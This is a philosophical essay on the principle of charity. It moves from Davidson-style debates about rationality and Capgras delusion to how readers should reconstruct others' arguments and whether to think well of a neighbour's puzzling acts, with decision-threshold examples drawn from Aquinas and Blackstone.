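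The comparison with stumbling fits the selection task badly. Tired speakers stumble in all sorts of ways, but most people who fail Wason's puzzle make one of two mistakes. Ragni and colleagues also simulated each experiment 10,000 times, with simulated participants choosing each card independently of the others. Real people's selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, so people seem to think about the cards together. Cohen could answer that the puzzle creates an illusion, like a stick that looks bent in water, and that illusions are systematic too.

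The American philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already raised a more serious difficulty in 1980. Many gamblers think that after a run of reds, black is due. Some would still think so after reflection, and their principles and particular judgements might fit together well. If that is all good reasoning requires, the gambler's fallacy is good reasoning for them. Cohen avoids calling people irrational by lowering the standard of good reasoning to whatever they settle on.

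Christopher Cherniak, in his 1986 book on minimal rationality, asked how much rationality a person needs in order to have beliefs at all. Perfect consistency can't be the requirement, because nobody could check for it. A truth table for 100 independent statements has 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. There are shortcuts for many cases, but a person can't compare everything he believes with everything else. Cherniak held that a believer must make some of the inferences appropriate to his beliefs and desires, but need not make all of them or any particular one.

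To support this, Cherniak and later Stich imagined people who find our easy inferences hard and our hard ones easy. Ludwig doubts that the story makes sense. These people are supposed to reason with our concepts, but we wouldn't credit anyone with a concept who couldn't see the simplest inferences that depend on it. A person who can't get from "It's cold and wet" to "It's wet" doesn't have our concept of "and", even if he seems to prove harder things with it. This argument is close to Quine's second argument about logic. It is convincing for very simple steps, but it doesn't show that people must make the step to the 7 to have our concepts.

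Ludwig mainly replies that we can identify errors only against a largely rational background. To say that a student got the cards wrong, the psychologist has to assume that she heard the instructions, wanted to follow them, believed the cards had something on the back, and chose the D card because she thought it would help. If she might equally have been picking the prettiest cards, she made no mistake in reasoning. In a comparison Ludwig borrows from Ernest Sosa, experiments that find people falling short of a standard don't show that they are irrational, just as an eye chart beyond human eyesight wouldn't show that most of us see badly.

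This is right about what the psychologist takes for granted, but the background it describes is modest enough that Cherniak could accept all of it. Since Ludwig sets no exact limit either, his "largely rational" and Cherniak's "minimally rational" may describe the same people.

### The husband who says his wife is an impostor

Unlike the students, who tend to accept correction, people with Capgras delusion usually don't. The French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras and his colleague Jean Reboul-Lachaux described the condition in 1923, in a woman who said that doubles had replaced members of her family. A patient typically agrees that the woman in the kitchen looks exactly like his wife but insists that she is somebody else. The delusion occurs in schizophrenia, in dementia and after brain injury.

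In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that these patients recognise a familiar face without the feeling that normally goes with it. They and their colleagues later measured tiny changes in sweating as five patients looked at faces. Most people react more strongly to faces they know than to strangers' faces, but these patients did not.

The psychologist Brendan Maher argued in the 1970s that delusions are reasonable attempts to explain very strange experiences. This allows a charitable reading of a man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, if he no longer has any feeling of knowing her when he sees her. But some people with damage to the frontal lobes also lack the normal reaction to familiar faces, and they don't conclude that their relatives are impostors. The man also has evidence that the woman is his wife, since she knows things such as where they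 spent their honeymoon. The missing feeling may explain why the idea occurs to him, but it doesn't explain why he keeps believing it despite this evidence.

Patients differ greatly in what they do about the belief. In 1979 the neurologist Michael Alexander and his colleagues reported the case of a man who, after a severe head injury, maintained that a nearly identical family had replaced his wife and five children. He got on well with the new wife, wasn't angry with the old one for leaving, and was grateful to her for finding a substitute. He agreed that he would find such a story very hard to believe if somebody told it to him, but he kept his belief. Many patients similarly make no effort to find the missing person. Others become frightened or hostile, and a few attack the supposed impostor. Hans Förstl and colleagues reviewed 260 published cases of this and related delusions in 1991 and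 found reports of violence in about 18%, although doctors are probably more likely to publish dramatic cases.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti uses delusions to argue against Davidson. Her argument, applied to the husband, runs roughly as follows:

1. His belief fits badly with the rest of what he believes, has very little evidence behind it, and survives everything that his family and doctors say against it.
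2. We still understand what he believes, and we use it to explain and predict what he does. He has moved into the spare room because he thinks that the woman in his bed is a stranger.
3. So a person can have beliefs, and we can find out what they are, without his being rational about them.

A defender of Davidson could reply that the husband is rational about nearly everything else. Bortolotti has two answers. First, Davidson expected people to correct an inconsistency once they noticed it, but the man with two families could see how his story sounded and carried on as before. Second, prejudices and superstitions share many of the faults of delusions, and nobody doubts that ordinary people believe them. If those faults ruled out belief, far fewer people would count as having beliefs.

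### Is a delusion an ordinary belief?

Some philosophers reply that we have misdescribed the husband's state of mind. Gregory Currie suggests that he imagines that his wife is an impostor and mistakes this for believing it. We can imagine things without having evidence for them, fitting them into the rest of our views, or acting on them, so Currie's account would explain why the man with two families never looked for the first one. German Berrios, a psychiatrist, went further and called delusions empty speech acts, which have the form of assertions but don't express beliefs. French similarly suggested that when the Azande assent to a sentence, they may sometimes be expressing something weaker than holding it true.

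These replies work best for patients who do not act on their delusions. If a man says his wife is a stranger and barricades his bedroom door against her, it is hard to describe him as merely imagining this, and it would be odd to call his words empty when they explain the barricade. There may be no single answer for all patients, because some delusions guide action much as beliefs do, others hardly guide it at all, and the same patient may change from one month to the next.

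John Campbell asks whether a man who rejects all the usual ways of checking whether someone is his wife, such as her memories and the testimony of people who know her, still means what we mean by "my wife". As in Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl, he may be using the words differently. But there are good reasons to take him literally. He uses "wife" normally about other men's wives, expects his real wife to remember the wedding, and may worry about where she is sleeping. Interpreting him as meaning only that his wife seems distant would make him more sensible, but he would say it was wrong.

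Bortolotti is therefore right that we can understand a belief without finding it reasonable, even when the person who holds it won't reconsider it. Her case is weaker against the claim that understanding a belief requires a rational background. We understand the husband because he knows what a wife is, knows that two people can look alike, and concludes that this woman shouldn't be in his bed. Some psychiatric patients speak in phrases that lack even these connections, and listeners often can't tell what they believe.

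### How much irrationality can charity admit?

O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, tests the limits of charity with an imaginary city whose citizens feel morally obliged to believe whatever anyone tells them. Mischievous tourists have told them many falsehoods. The citizens believe from their own investigations that the earth is round, and from the tourists that it is flat. They say they expect no rain, yet take their raincoats. They argue fiercely that meat is murder and then enjoy steak tartare. O'Brien thinks we can understand them despite these contradictions, because we know how they came by their beliefs, and because at any moment a citizen is aware of at most one belief in each contradictory pair.

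The example is a good objection to the view that most of a speaker's beliefs must be consistent with one another. But each of the citizens' beliefs, while it is active, still leads to the right sort of action, so somebody who thinks that it will rain picks up a raincoat. O'Brien accepts that if the citizens were too often paralysed between two beliefs, we could no longer tell what they believed. So even without overall consistency, each belief must still be connected to its obvious consequences and to what the person does.

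This gives a rough answer for the husband. His interpreter has at least three readings to choose from: he believes that his wife is an impostor, he is playing with the idea, or he means that she has become cold to him. The interpreter can choose between them as long as they lead her to expect different behavior, such as whether he will undress in front of the woman or ask the police to look for his wife. But if he introduced the woman as both his wife and a stranger, asked the police to find his wife while holding the woman's hand, and couldn't say what would count as his wife coming home, all three readings would fit equally well, and charity would give the interpreter no reason to prefer one. The point where charity stops helping can't be defined by a percentage of rational beliefs. It comes sooner for a speaker whose language we are still learning, since we can't ask him what he means.

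An interpreter can also make charity useless by excusing too much. Someone can invent a question that makes almost any choice of cards correct, and if that were enough to excuse a student, nobody would ever reason badly. Stenning and van Lambalgen's change of wording shows how to avoid this. Anyone who claims that the students were answering a different question should say which one, then ask it and see whether the students' answers change.

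## Improving another person's argument: does charity respect the speaker?

A psychologist who decides that a student was answering a different question credits her with a better answer than the one she gave. Readers do something similar when they tidy up an argument before judging it. Suppose Joan writes to her local paper:

> The council mustn't close the Mill Lane library. My mother took me there every Saturday, and now I take my grandson. It belongs to us, not to them. Whenever I go in it's packed, so obviously the whole town wants to keep it.

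The council owns the building, so her claim about whose it is looks false. She also draws a conclusion about the whole town from what she sees on Saturday mornings. A sympathetic reader might put it like this:

> Families here have relied on the library for generations. The council may hold the deeds, but we have a claim on the place too, and the council shouldn't close it without consulting us. It's still busy, at least on Saturdays, so a lot of people would miss it.

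Joan reads this and says it is what she meant. A councillor on the finance committee prefers another version:

> The library costs £60,000 a year and gets 40,000 visits, so each visit costs £1.50. The council gets less for its money almost everywhere else, so it should look for savings elsewhere first.

This may well be the stronger argument, but it isn't Joan's, because she has never thought about what a visit costs. The two arguments have the same conclusion, but different considerations would defeat them. If visits fell to 8,000 a year, each would cost £7.50, which would seriously weaken the councillor's argument, but Joan would be just as sure that the council had no right to close the place.

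The first rewriting resembles what an audience does with Mrs Malaprop's "derangement of epitaphs". She is answering a letter that mocks her for using hard words she doesn't understand, and she means to boast of her skill with epithets. She might not enjoy hearing about the slip, but she could hardly complain that her listeners had missed her point, since they change only her words. The councillor, by contrast, keeps Joan's conclusion but changes her reason for it.

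The objection that charity fails to respect speakers is about changes like the councillor's. Someone who argues offers a reason of her own and asks other people to consider it. An interpreter who looks for the most sensible reading has to judge what is sensible by his own standards. Where hers differ, he may accept or reject a reason she never gave. Her own reason then goes unanswered, although everybody may think it has been answered. Stevens (2025) adds in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* that such a reading is even harder to protest against than an unkind one, because people resent complaints about a favour.

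### How much should a reader repair?

Scriven told readers to make a passage mean something that a sensible person would be more likely to have meant, even if they had to reword it slightly. The Canadian philosopher Ralph Johnson thought this went too far. In a 1981 essay that Lewiński quotes, Johnson complained that the arguer supplied only a skeleton and the critic had to provide the flesh and blood. "This is not charity; it is welfare!" he wrote. He wanted to reserve charity for fully stated arguments by serious people on serious matters.

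Johnson argued mainly on behalf of critics, who shouldn't have to do other people's work or overlook bad reasoning. Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, defended the arguer as well. She distinguished three policies. Truistic charity is just careful reading. Under strong charity, the reader looks for the most plausible and best-reasoned version of a passage, even when the evidence points to a worse one. Under moderate charity, which she favoured, the reader chooses the most plausible version only when the wording, the context and what we know about the author leave several readings open.

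One of her examples is a letter-writer who says that Calgary is an unfriendly city because people at its zoo were unfriendly to him. The word "because" shows that he is giving a reason, so under moderate charity we still read him as making a hasty argument. Another writer, opposing licences for cats, says that you can no more license cats than you can license the wind. He is probably joking, so under moderate charity we don't count the comparison as part of his argument, although Johnson found that his students commonly took it as a serious analogy.

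Moderate charity lets us read Joan's "It belongs to us" as a moral claim, since she has just mentioned three generations of her family. It gives no support to the councillor's figures. It also seems to leave her with the claim about the whole town, because she plainly wrote it. Joan was glad to see that claim narrowed to "a lot of people", so she welcomes more repair than Govier would allow. Staying close to a person's words is a different aim from giving her a version she would accept, even if the two usually go together.

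Govier feared that if we are too charitable, we "seek understanding of others to find only ourselves". People argue because they disagree, or might, and they hope to learn from the disagreement. Readers who interpret everyone as sensible by their own standards lose that chance. Govier based moderate charity on the purpose of arguing. We may presume that someone who seems to be arguing is trying to give good reasons, until we get evidence to the contrary, but this presumption does not cover a twenty-second television advertisement.

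The philosopher Jonathan Adler defended a stronger policy, arguing that we read arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, and that the strongest version gives the most severe test. The councillor could defend his figures this way. Govier replied that adding premises means testing a different argument, and that if only the conclusion mattered, we could gather our own evidence and skip the interpreting. The Swedish political scientist Evert Vedung suggested that charity makes most sense when we are assessing a position rather than a particular person's argument for it. That distinction seems right. The councillor should think about the cost of a visit before he votes, whoever brought it up, but he shouldn't tell Joan that he has considered her argument.

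Other readers also have an interest in how a critic interprets an argument. In 1984 the newspaper columnist William Gold wrote that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". He may have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would last another ten or twenty years. A critic applying strong charity would attribute the more modest claim to him. But he had perhaps 100,000 readers, and some could accept the modest claim and come away believing the bold one. Govier thought a critic with an audience of her own had a duty to point out the ambiguity, even if it might seem generous to resolve it for Gold.

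### Great minds and crazy views

Historians of philosophy are similarly tempted to improve the arguments of authors they admire. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett, whose 1983 paper Govier draws on, argue that Hegel used the ordinary German words for "and" and "not" and meant that motion is contradictory. Explaining away the contradiction would fail to take him seriously. Quine's maxim gives little support for doing so, because translators' understanding of those two German words is about as well tested as anything in a dictionary.

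Melamed (2013) begins *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza* with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's contrast between good philosophers, who follow arguments to disturbing conclusions, and fundamentalist believers. According to Stevens's summary, Melamed complains that commentators dismiss good evidence that an author held a view because they think the view is crazy and the author was a great mind. Spinoza wrote, for example, that all individual things are animate to some degree. A commentator who finds this silly might take him to mean only that all things obey laws of nature. The commentator's readers then lose the chance to learn how an intelligent person could see the world so differently, and to say exactly what is wrong with that view.

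Spinoza is dead and can't be offended when commentators improve his arguments, so the loss falls mainly on his readers. A patient commentator can sometimes show from the text that a view was less crazy than it looked. But a commentator whose only evidence is that Spinoza was clever has merely assumed this.

### Can it be disrespectful to refuse charity?

In an earlier paper, *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (2021), Stevens argued that respect counts in favour of charity. When you start an argument with someone, you at least pretend to regard her as an equal whose reasons will count. If you then make no effort to find out what her reasons are, you benefit from her serious attention to your reasons without giving hers the same attention. Stevens calls this a humiliating deception.

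Stevens adds two arguments about harm. The first draws on research by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, which she takes to show that people feel like valued members of a group when others invite them to argue and sincerely try to understand them. Only pretending to listen, she argues, has the opposite effect. The second argument is that people who get no real hearing lose their influence on decisions that affect them. She compares this to letting someone raise her hand in a vote and then not counting her vote.

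She therefore rejects Johnson's view that sloppy arguments deserve little effort. Many people argue clumsily because they can't do better or are still working out what they think, and they deserve as much respect as articulate people. But more important moral reasons can outweigh the duty, and nobody owes patience to a person who writes nonsense on purpose to annoy others.

The charge of deception fits a councillor who invites letters and throws them away, but not one who reads Joan's letter quickly and honestly takes her to be claiming legal ownership. Stevens accepts that someone can argue sincerely and still go by the reading that comes naturally, and in her 2025 paper she suspects that most uncharitable readers never notice another. If so, the argument from deception doesn't apply to most of the cases she cares about. The arguments about harm still apply, since Joan loses her say whether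 or not anyone meant to ignore her.

This is consistent with the objection to the councillor's figures. Both complaints assume that Joan deserves to have her own reason heard, which doesn't happen if a reader carelessly misses it or over-generously replaces it. Stevens asks readers to make an effort to find out what Joan means, and they can do that without improving her argument by their own standards.

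### Three kinds of charity

In 2025 Stevens named different kinds of interpretive charity. In egocentric charity, the interpreter looks for a version of the argument that is strong from his own point of view, as the councillor did, while in emic charity he looks for one that is strong from the arguer's. The word "emic" comes from linguistics and anthropology, where an emic account of a custom explains how it makes sense to the people who practise it. A councillor using emic charity would find out what the library has meant to families like Joan's, until he could see why she thinks years of use have made it theirs.

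Stevens thinks emic charity alone also fails to answer the respect objection. She borrows an example about a person in a desert who has angered a poisonous snake and believes that running away is the only hope. In fact, this snake attacks whatever moves. Running is reasonable from that person's point of view, but the facts are a reason to stand still. Someone who only explained why running seemed sensible would understand the person without helping them.

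In the same way, a councillor who tells Joan he can see why she feels as she does has treated her as something to explain. He hasn't asked whether she is right that long use of a library limits what a council may do with it.

Complex charity combines the two. The councillor first works out Joan's reason as she sees it, then looks for something in it that he could accept. He might think, for example, that an employer shouldn't suddenly scrap a pension scheme that its staff have planned their lives around. If their reliance counts, Joan's may too. Or he may find no such link and be left with an objection that Joan may not like, but that answers what she said: people relied on the number 12 bus for forty years, and that gave them no right to keep it for ever.

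Stevens admits that complex charity can be a bad idea. Some recruiters for the radical right try to immerse people so thoroughly in the movement's outlook that it replaces their own. Other arguers demand that a listener enter into a worldview that humiliates her. People may protect themselves. Stevens argues that this problem isn't unique to complex charity, because nobody should be arguing in good faith in these situations anyway.

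Stevens says that an interpreter who starts to distort the argument at the second step will notice, since by then he understands the arguer's reason. That is true only if the first step went well. Suppose the councillor decides that Joan's letter is really about missing her mother. He looks for a part of this he can share, and agrees that a building full of family memories is worth something. He has followed both steps, yet he has turned a claim about rights into a feeling. He won't notice, because he is checking his second reading against a mistaken first one.

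Complex charity therefore answers the respect objection as a description of what to aim for. It doesn't tell an interpreter whether he has succeeded.

### Charity to one side at the expense of the other

So far Joan has had no opponent. Lewiński points out that most arguments have two sides, and that generosity to one can be unfair to the other. In his example, graduate students talk on a Monday about a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't so bad, because "Some of us managed to get a ticket!" A friend asks how many.

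Suppose only one of them got in. If "some" means "one or more", as it does in logic, the speaker has said something true, and a friend who objects that one person is not "some" is attacking a claim the speaker did not make. If "some" means at least three, as it usually does in conversation, the objection is fair. An outside judge who interprets the speaker charitably makes the friend look dishonest or slow, and one who interprets the friend charitably makes the speaker look wrong. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity.

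It isn't even clear which reading of an argument is the strongest. In "Don't trust him, he's a liar," the premise is easy to prove if a liar is anyone who has ever told a lie, but it then gives hardly any reason for distrust. Reading "liar" as someone who lies habitually gives a much better reason, but the premise becomes much harder to prove. Joan faces the same trade-off, since "packed on Saturdays" is easier to defend than "packed" but gives her conclusion less support.

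Lewiński recommends that the judge first try to settle the matter from the wording and the context, and then look for a reading both sides accept. Charity should decide only if neither works, and the setting determines who gets it. In a classroom it goes to the student who makes a claim. In a criminal trial it goes to the defence, because the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The arguers needn't be charitable and may raise the easiest objection, provided it rests on a plausible reading.

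Stevens replies that this freedom is acceptable only when the two sides are about equally skilled and care somewhat more about the truth than about winning. If Joan faced the council's barrister at a public meeting, we could not safely assume either condition.

Cuevas Alvear and Jiménez (2025), in *Dialectic, Argumentation and the Principle of Charity*, defend charity from Davidson's point of view. They say it can't be just one strategy among others, because people have to understand each other before they can meaningfully disagree. They also grant that charity alone isn't enough for a judge to choose between two opposed views. This seems right, but it doesn't help the students, who understand each other's English well enough and only need a fair way to deal with "some". Often the judge can say that the remark is true on one reading and false on the other. Lewiński worries that this option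 would produce too many versions of a single discussion, but it looks like the best one when only one word is disputed.

In *The Charitability Gap*, Lockard (2023) suggests that academic philosophers tend to read some people charitably and to expect charity from others. She is especially concerned with responses to criticism of racist or sexist texts. For example, a student might object to Aristotle's remark that women can deliberate but that their deliberation lacks authority, and her teacher might tell her to be more charitable. Lockard thinks that such replies lead critics to keep quiet about what their audience won't take in, and that philosophers who are already marginal in the discipline receive these replies disproportionately often.

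According to Stevens, Lockard finds that the respect objection applies here as well. Mainstream readers rebuild a minority philosopher's argument in terms they find comfortable, and the easier version replaces the original. So a minority philosopher may have to read Aristotle charitably while other people rewrite her own paper.

Examples alone can't show how wide the gap is. That would require comparing, say, referees' reports on similar papers by different kinds of author. But one part of the complaint doesn't depend on such a comparison. A bare call for charity dismisses an objection without showing what is wrong with it, and leaves the objector to work out the answer. A teacher who thinks the student has misread Aristotle should offer the better reading and the passage that supports it. Lockard herself is reluctant to give up charity altogether.

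### Asking the speaker

The councillor could have avoided his mistake about Joan's mother by telephoning Joan. Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, build such checks into the principle itself. They propose a few steps for people to take during an argument to check that they understand each other and that bias isn't misleading them. They model their proposal on a rule that Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, wrote in the sixteenth century. In the translation printed in Holy Cross Magazine's *Suppose We All Presupposed?*, good Christians should be more ready to interpret a neighbour's statement favourably than to condemn it. If they can't, they should "ask how the other means it", and correct the neighbour with love if the meaning is wrong.

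Loyola's rule gives Joan a chance to explain herself before anyone condemns her. But as it stands, it doesn't meet the respect objection, because it requires people to ask what a speaker meant only when they can't find a favourable reading, and the councillor had already found one that pleased him. To protect Joan, he would have to ask even when he thinks he understands her, especially when his version of her argument sounds like something he would say.

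Asking speakers what they meant takes time. If the council receives 300 letters about the library, a ten-minute call to each writer will take 50 hours in total. Stevens notes that nobody can check every argument, so readers must first notice which ones they may have misread, and noticing already takes some charity. In her earlier paper, she adds that asking can be rude or impractical, for instance on social media, and that the speaker may be unable to put the point any better. Such a speaker may need the listener to suggest wordings for her to correct.

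Another problem is that a speaker may accept a suggested wording she didn't originally mean. Lewiński imagines a struggling arguer who hears a bystander offer a better version of her argument and gratefully says that this is what she was trying to say. She may be right, but she may also have just adopted the better argument without being able to tell the difference, or be covering up a mistake. Joan wants to save the library, so if the councillor reads her his figures and asks, "Is that what you meant?", she may well say yes, especially given his position. Her acceptance of the first rewriting was therefore weaker evidence of what she meant than it seemed.

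It is better to ask Joan what would change her mind. The councillor can ask whether she would still oppose the closure if each visit cost £15. If she says of course she would, cost was never her reason. He can also ask whether she would feel the same about a library that opened last year. This works because different facts would defeat the rival versions of her argument, and Joan can answer the questions without judging anyone's wording.

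When there is no time to ask the author, or the author is dead, as Spinoza is, a reader can still say which argument is the author's and which is the reader's own. The councillor might tell the committee that Joan thinks the town's families have a right to the library, and that he thinks the cost of each visit makes a better case. This takes him one more sentence, and anyone who doubts his account of Joan's argument can check her letter.

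## A neighbour's puzzling act: what should defeat a charitable reading

Joan explained herself in a letter, but people often act without explaining anything. In *Interpretation under Oppression*, Flowerree imagines a neighbour, Steve, who throws a party for the whole neighbourhood and sets off $50,000 worth of fireworks. He may love the neighbourhood, or he may want to show off his money. He may be trying to woo Diane, another neighbour, who hates ostentatious displays, or to terrorise the dog next door.

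The dog's owner could leave the question open if she never had to deal with Steve. But he will ask her tomorrow whether she enjoyed the show, and she has to decide where to walk the dog. Flowerree says that in such cases we have to "endorse" an interpretation, which means relying on it in practice whether or not we fully believe it.

Under the principle of charity, the owner should choose the best interpretation, but an interpretation can be best in several ways. Flowerree distinguishes versions of the principle that favour true beliefs, coherence between beliefs and desires, and good will. If Steve is wooing Diane, he means well and his plan makes sense to him, but he is wrong about what she likes. If he wants to terrorise the dog, he is well informed and has chosen an effective method, so only the good-will version counts against this reading. People who follow Hanlon's razor, the saying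 that we should never attribute to malice what stupidity can explain, would accept a reading that makes Steve less clever if it also makes him kinder.

### Two reasons to think well of Steve

Flowerree divides the arguments for charity into epistemic and moral ones. The epistemic argument is that charitable interpretations are true, or at least likely to be. The moral argument is that we owe people charitable interpretations, because we wrong them when we mistakenly attribute irrationality or ill will to them.

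Davidson's arguments give the epistemic defence some support for charity about beliefs, but none for charity about good will. A man can be right about nearly everything around him, including what frightens dogs, and still be spiteful. The owner needs evidence about people before she can presume that Steve means well because people usually do. She has plenty of evidence about neighbours who give parties, but not much about any who spend $50,000 doing so.

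The moral defence doesn't depend on how often people mean well. In another of Flowerree's examples, Anna and Bill's child commits a terrible, carefully planned crime. The community decides Anna and Bill must have been negligent parents. The couple lose their friends, suffer harassment and eventually move away. A careful investigation then finds that they were loving and competent, and that no reasonable amount of supervision would have revealed the plan.

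The theologian Thomas Aquinas gave the classic version of this defence in the thirteenth century. In *Whether doubts should be interpreted for the best?*, part of his *Summa Theologica*, he argues that we injure a person just by thinking ill of him without sufficient cause. He concludes that we should interpret whatever is doubtful in a person's favour unless we have "evident indications" that he is wicked. Aquinas considers the objection that we should expect the worst because people mostly do wrong. He replies that someone who thinks well of others may be wrong more often than not, but that it is better to make this mistake often than to think ill of a good man less often, because only the second mistake injures anybody.

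Aquinas limits this rule to judgements about people. Our opinion of a thing cannot harm it, so when we judge things we should aim only at the truth.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers now defend a similar idea called doxastic wronging, which means wronging a person by what one believes about them. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, retell an example by Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder. You have stopped drinking, and at a reception a colleague spills wine on your sleeve. At home your partner smells it and believes you are drinking again. You may feel your partner owes you an apology, even if they have said nothing.

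Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, discusses how a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington took the historian John Hope Franklin for one of the staff. Franklin was the club's first Black member, and almost all the staff were Black, so her guess was statistically a good one, but it was also insulting.

The difficulty, according to *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White 2018), is that moral considerations don't bear on whether a belief is true, so they seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding or rejecting it. If the evidence is already too weak to support the belief, the moral considerations seem to add nothing.

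One answer is that we can use evidence to judge how probable something is, but not how probable it has to be before we accept it. Basu takes this point from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that scientists need much stronger evidence that a drug with a lethal ingredient is safe than that a machine is stamping belt buckles properly. The view that moral stakes can raise the standard of evidence for a belief is called moral encroachment. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner doubts that the Cosmos Club case requires it. She thinks the woman's mistake was simply to overlook the possibility that Franklin was a member. Basu replies that the woman should have considered this possibility even if he had worked there, because it would have been racist not to.

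Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone. Suppose your partner's confidence that you are drinking again rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but they still don't believe you are. You would object to this for much the same reason you would object to the belief, yet a higher standard for belief doesn't explain why, since your partner has no such belief. Enoch and Spectre look for the wrong in things close to the belief; for example, your partner may have owed you a chance to explain.

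Steve's neighbour doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she is deciding what to rely on when she talks to him and about him, and nobody doubts that a false accusation can wrong him. Enoch and Spectre's example does show, however, that a demanding standard of evidence can protect Steve from an accusation but not from a neighbour who is 80% sure that he hates her dog.

### How sure is sure enough?

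Aquinas's comparison of the two mistakes can be turned into a rule. Let p be the probability that the worse interpretation of Steve is true, a the cost of wrongly thinking ill of him, and b the cost of wrongly thinking well of him. If his neighbour accepts the worse interpretation, her expected cost is (1 − p) × a. If she accepts the better one, it is p × b. The worse interpretation has the lower expected cost when

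p > a/(a + b).

If wrongly thinking ill of Steve is nine times as bad as wrongly thinking well of him, then a = 9, b = 1 and the threshold is 0.9. Suppose she has ten neighbours like Steve, each with a probability of 0.8 of meaning harm. If she thinks well of them all, she will be wrong about roughly eight, for a total loss of 8. If she thinks ill of them all, she will be wrong about roughly two, for a total loss of 18. So Aquinas can consistently recommend thinking well of people even when that judgement is usually mistaken.

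The two defences of charity affect different parts of this rule. Evidence that neighbours usually mean well lowers p. The harm that a false accusation would do to Steve raises the threshold, but it isn't evidence about his motives, so his neighbour shouldn't also count it as a reason to think him innocent.

*Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) proposes a similar standard for criminal trials, which minimises the expected harm to society from false convictions and false acquittals combined. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. Courts using this threshold won't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict.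 If the probability of guilt were 0.95 in every case, they would convict everyone, and all their mistakes would be false convictions.

Aquinas says that thinking well of a wicked man injures nobody. Taken literally, this makes b zero and the threshold 1, so only certainty would justify thinking ill of anyone. But in *Whether it is unlawful to form a judgment from suspicions?* he asks only for the sort of certainty that suits human affairs, such as the word of suitable witnesses provides.

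But other people can suffer when we think too well of someone. If Steve is malicious and his next display might injure several people, b could be 27 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to 9/36, or 0.25, so his neighbour should accept the worse interpretation even if the odds are nearly three to one against it.

That would be unfair to Steve if accepting it meant telling the whole street that he is cruel. She can avoid this by deciding separately what to do and what to say. Keeping the dog indoors during the next display hardly harms Steve even if he is innocent. If a is 1 for this precaution and b is 27, she should take it once the probability of malice passes 1/28, or about 4%. If precautions make everyone safe, wrongly thinking well of him does less harm, so the threshold for blaming him rises again.

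Aquinas makes much the same distinction. He says that when we have to remedy some evil, it is useful to suppose the worst, because a remedy that works against a greater evil will also work against a lesser one. We can do this without deciding that the person is wicked.

### What should change her mind

*A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) surveys accounts of how presumptions work and what defeats them. On the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account, a presumption gives people something to assume when they must act without enough information. The need to act doesn't determine what they should assume, so a presumption also needs epistemic, moral or procedural support. It always allows for exceptions, and the stronger its support, the stronger the evidence needed to rebut it. On Walton's account, people can withdraw a presumption if they show that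 the circumstances are exceptional or that new evidence has falsified it.

Whatever makes people suspicious in practice, Steve's neighbour has good reason to reconsider if she learns any of the things in the table. The table shows how each would affect three presumptions about him.

| What she learns | That he is rational | That his beliefs are true | That he means well |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has a record of bad faith | stands | stands | undercut |
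| He has a motive to mislead her | stands | usually stands, but his word counts for less | undercut, as far as it rests on what he says |
| He keeps doing it after she complains | stands | stands, since he now knows about the dog | rebutted, unless he has another good reason |
| They are in a setting where nobody expects cooperation | stands | stands, but his word counts for less | undercut for moves within that setting |
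| He corrects himself | stands | rebutted if he admits a mistake | rebutted if he admits malice |

**A record of bad faith.** If Steve has cheated his neighbours before, the owner can no longer take for granted that he meant the fireworks kindly, though he may have. Aquinas traces suspicion to three causes: being wicked oneself, disliking the other person, and long experience of people's faults. Only experience brings us closer to certainty, so the owner should ask herself whether she suspects Steve because of his record or because she has never liked him. A record of lying isn't evidence that he is ill informed. Lewiński (2017), in *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions*, points out that liars care about the truth but choose to go against it.

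**A motive to mislead.** Suppose Steve says the fireworks were a gift to the street, and his neighbour learns that he needs her signature on a planning application. What he said may be true, but he would probably have said it even if it were false. A motive can also affect what a person believes. The nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately held that we should presume experts right about their own subjects. But he thought their bias towards whatever makes them look superior to everyone else was often an equally strong reason to doubt them.

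Repeated displays can defeat a charitable reading. Say the owner initially puts the chance of spite at 5%, and Steve is four times as likely to light his fireworks beside her fence if he is spiteful. The probability of spite rises to about 17% after one such display, 46% after two, 77% after three and 93% after four. Two displays are enough to pass a threshold of 0.25, but passing 0.9 takes four. This assumes that each display is separate evidence. If the only flat part of Steve's garden is beside the fence, one innocent reason explains all four, and she learns very little from the later displays. She would learn more by telling him about the dog and seeing whether he moves the fireworks.

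In some settings, people are not expected to cooperate. If Steve bluffs at poker, he is trying to mislead the other players, but this is no evidence that he wishes them ill. They have no reason to presume that his bets reveal his cards. Showing that they were playing poker is enough to defeat the usual presumption. As Godden and Walton note, disputing the facts that give rise to a presumption takes only ordinary argument.

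**The speaker's own correction.** Steve might say, "I thought you'd taken the dog to your sister's." In that case he was wrong about the dog but not malicious, and his readiness to say so is a small sign of good will. If he denies that he was courting Diane, he probably knows better than his neighbours, though he might well have other reasons to deny it. An admission that he meant to frighten the dog is more convincing, because he has little to gain by making it up.

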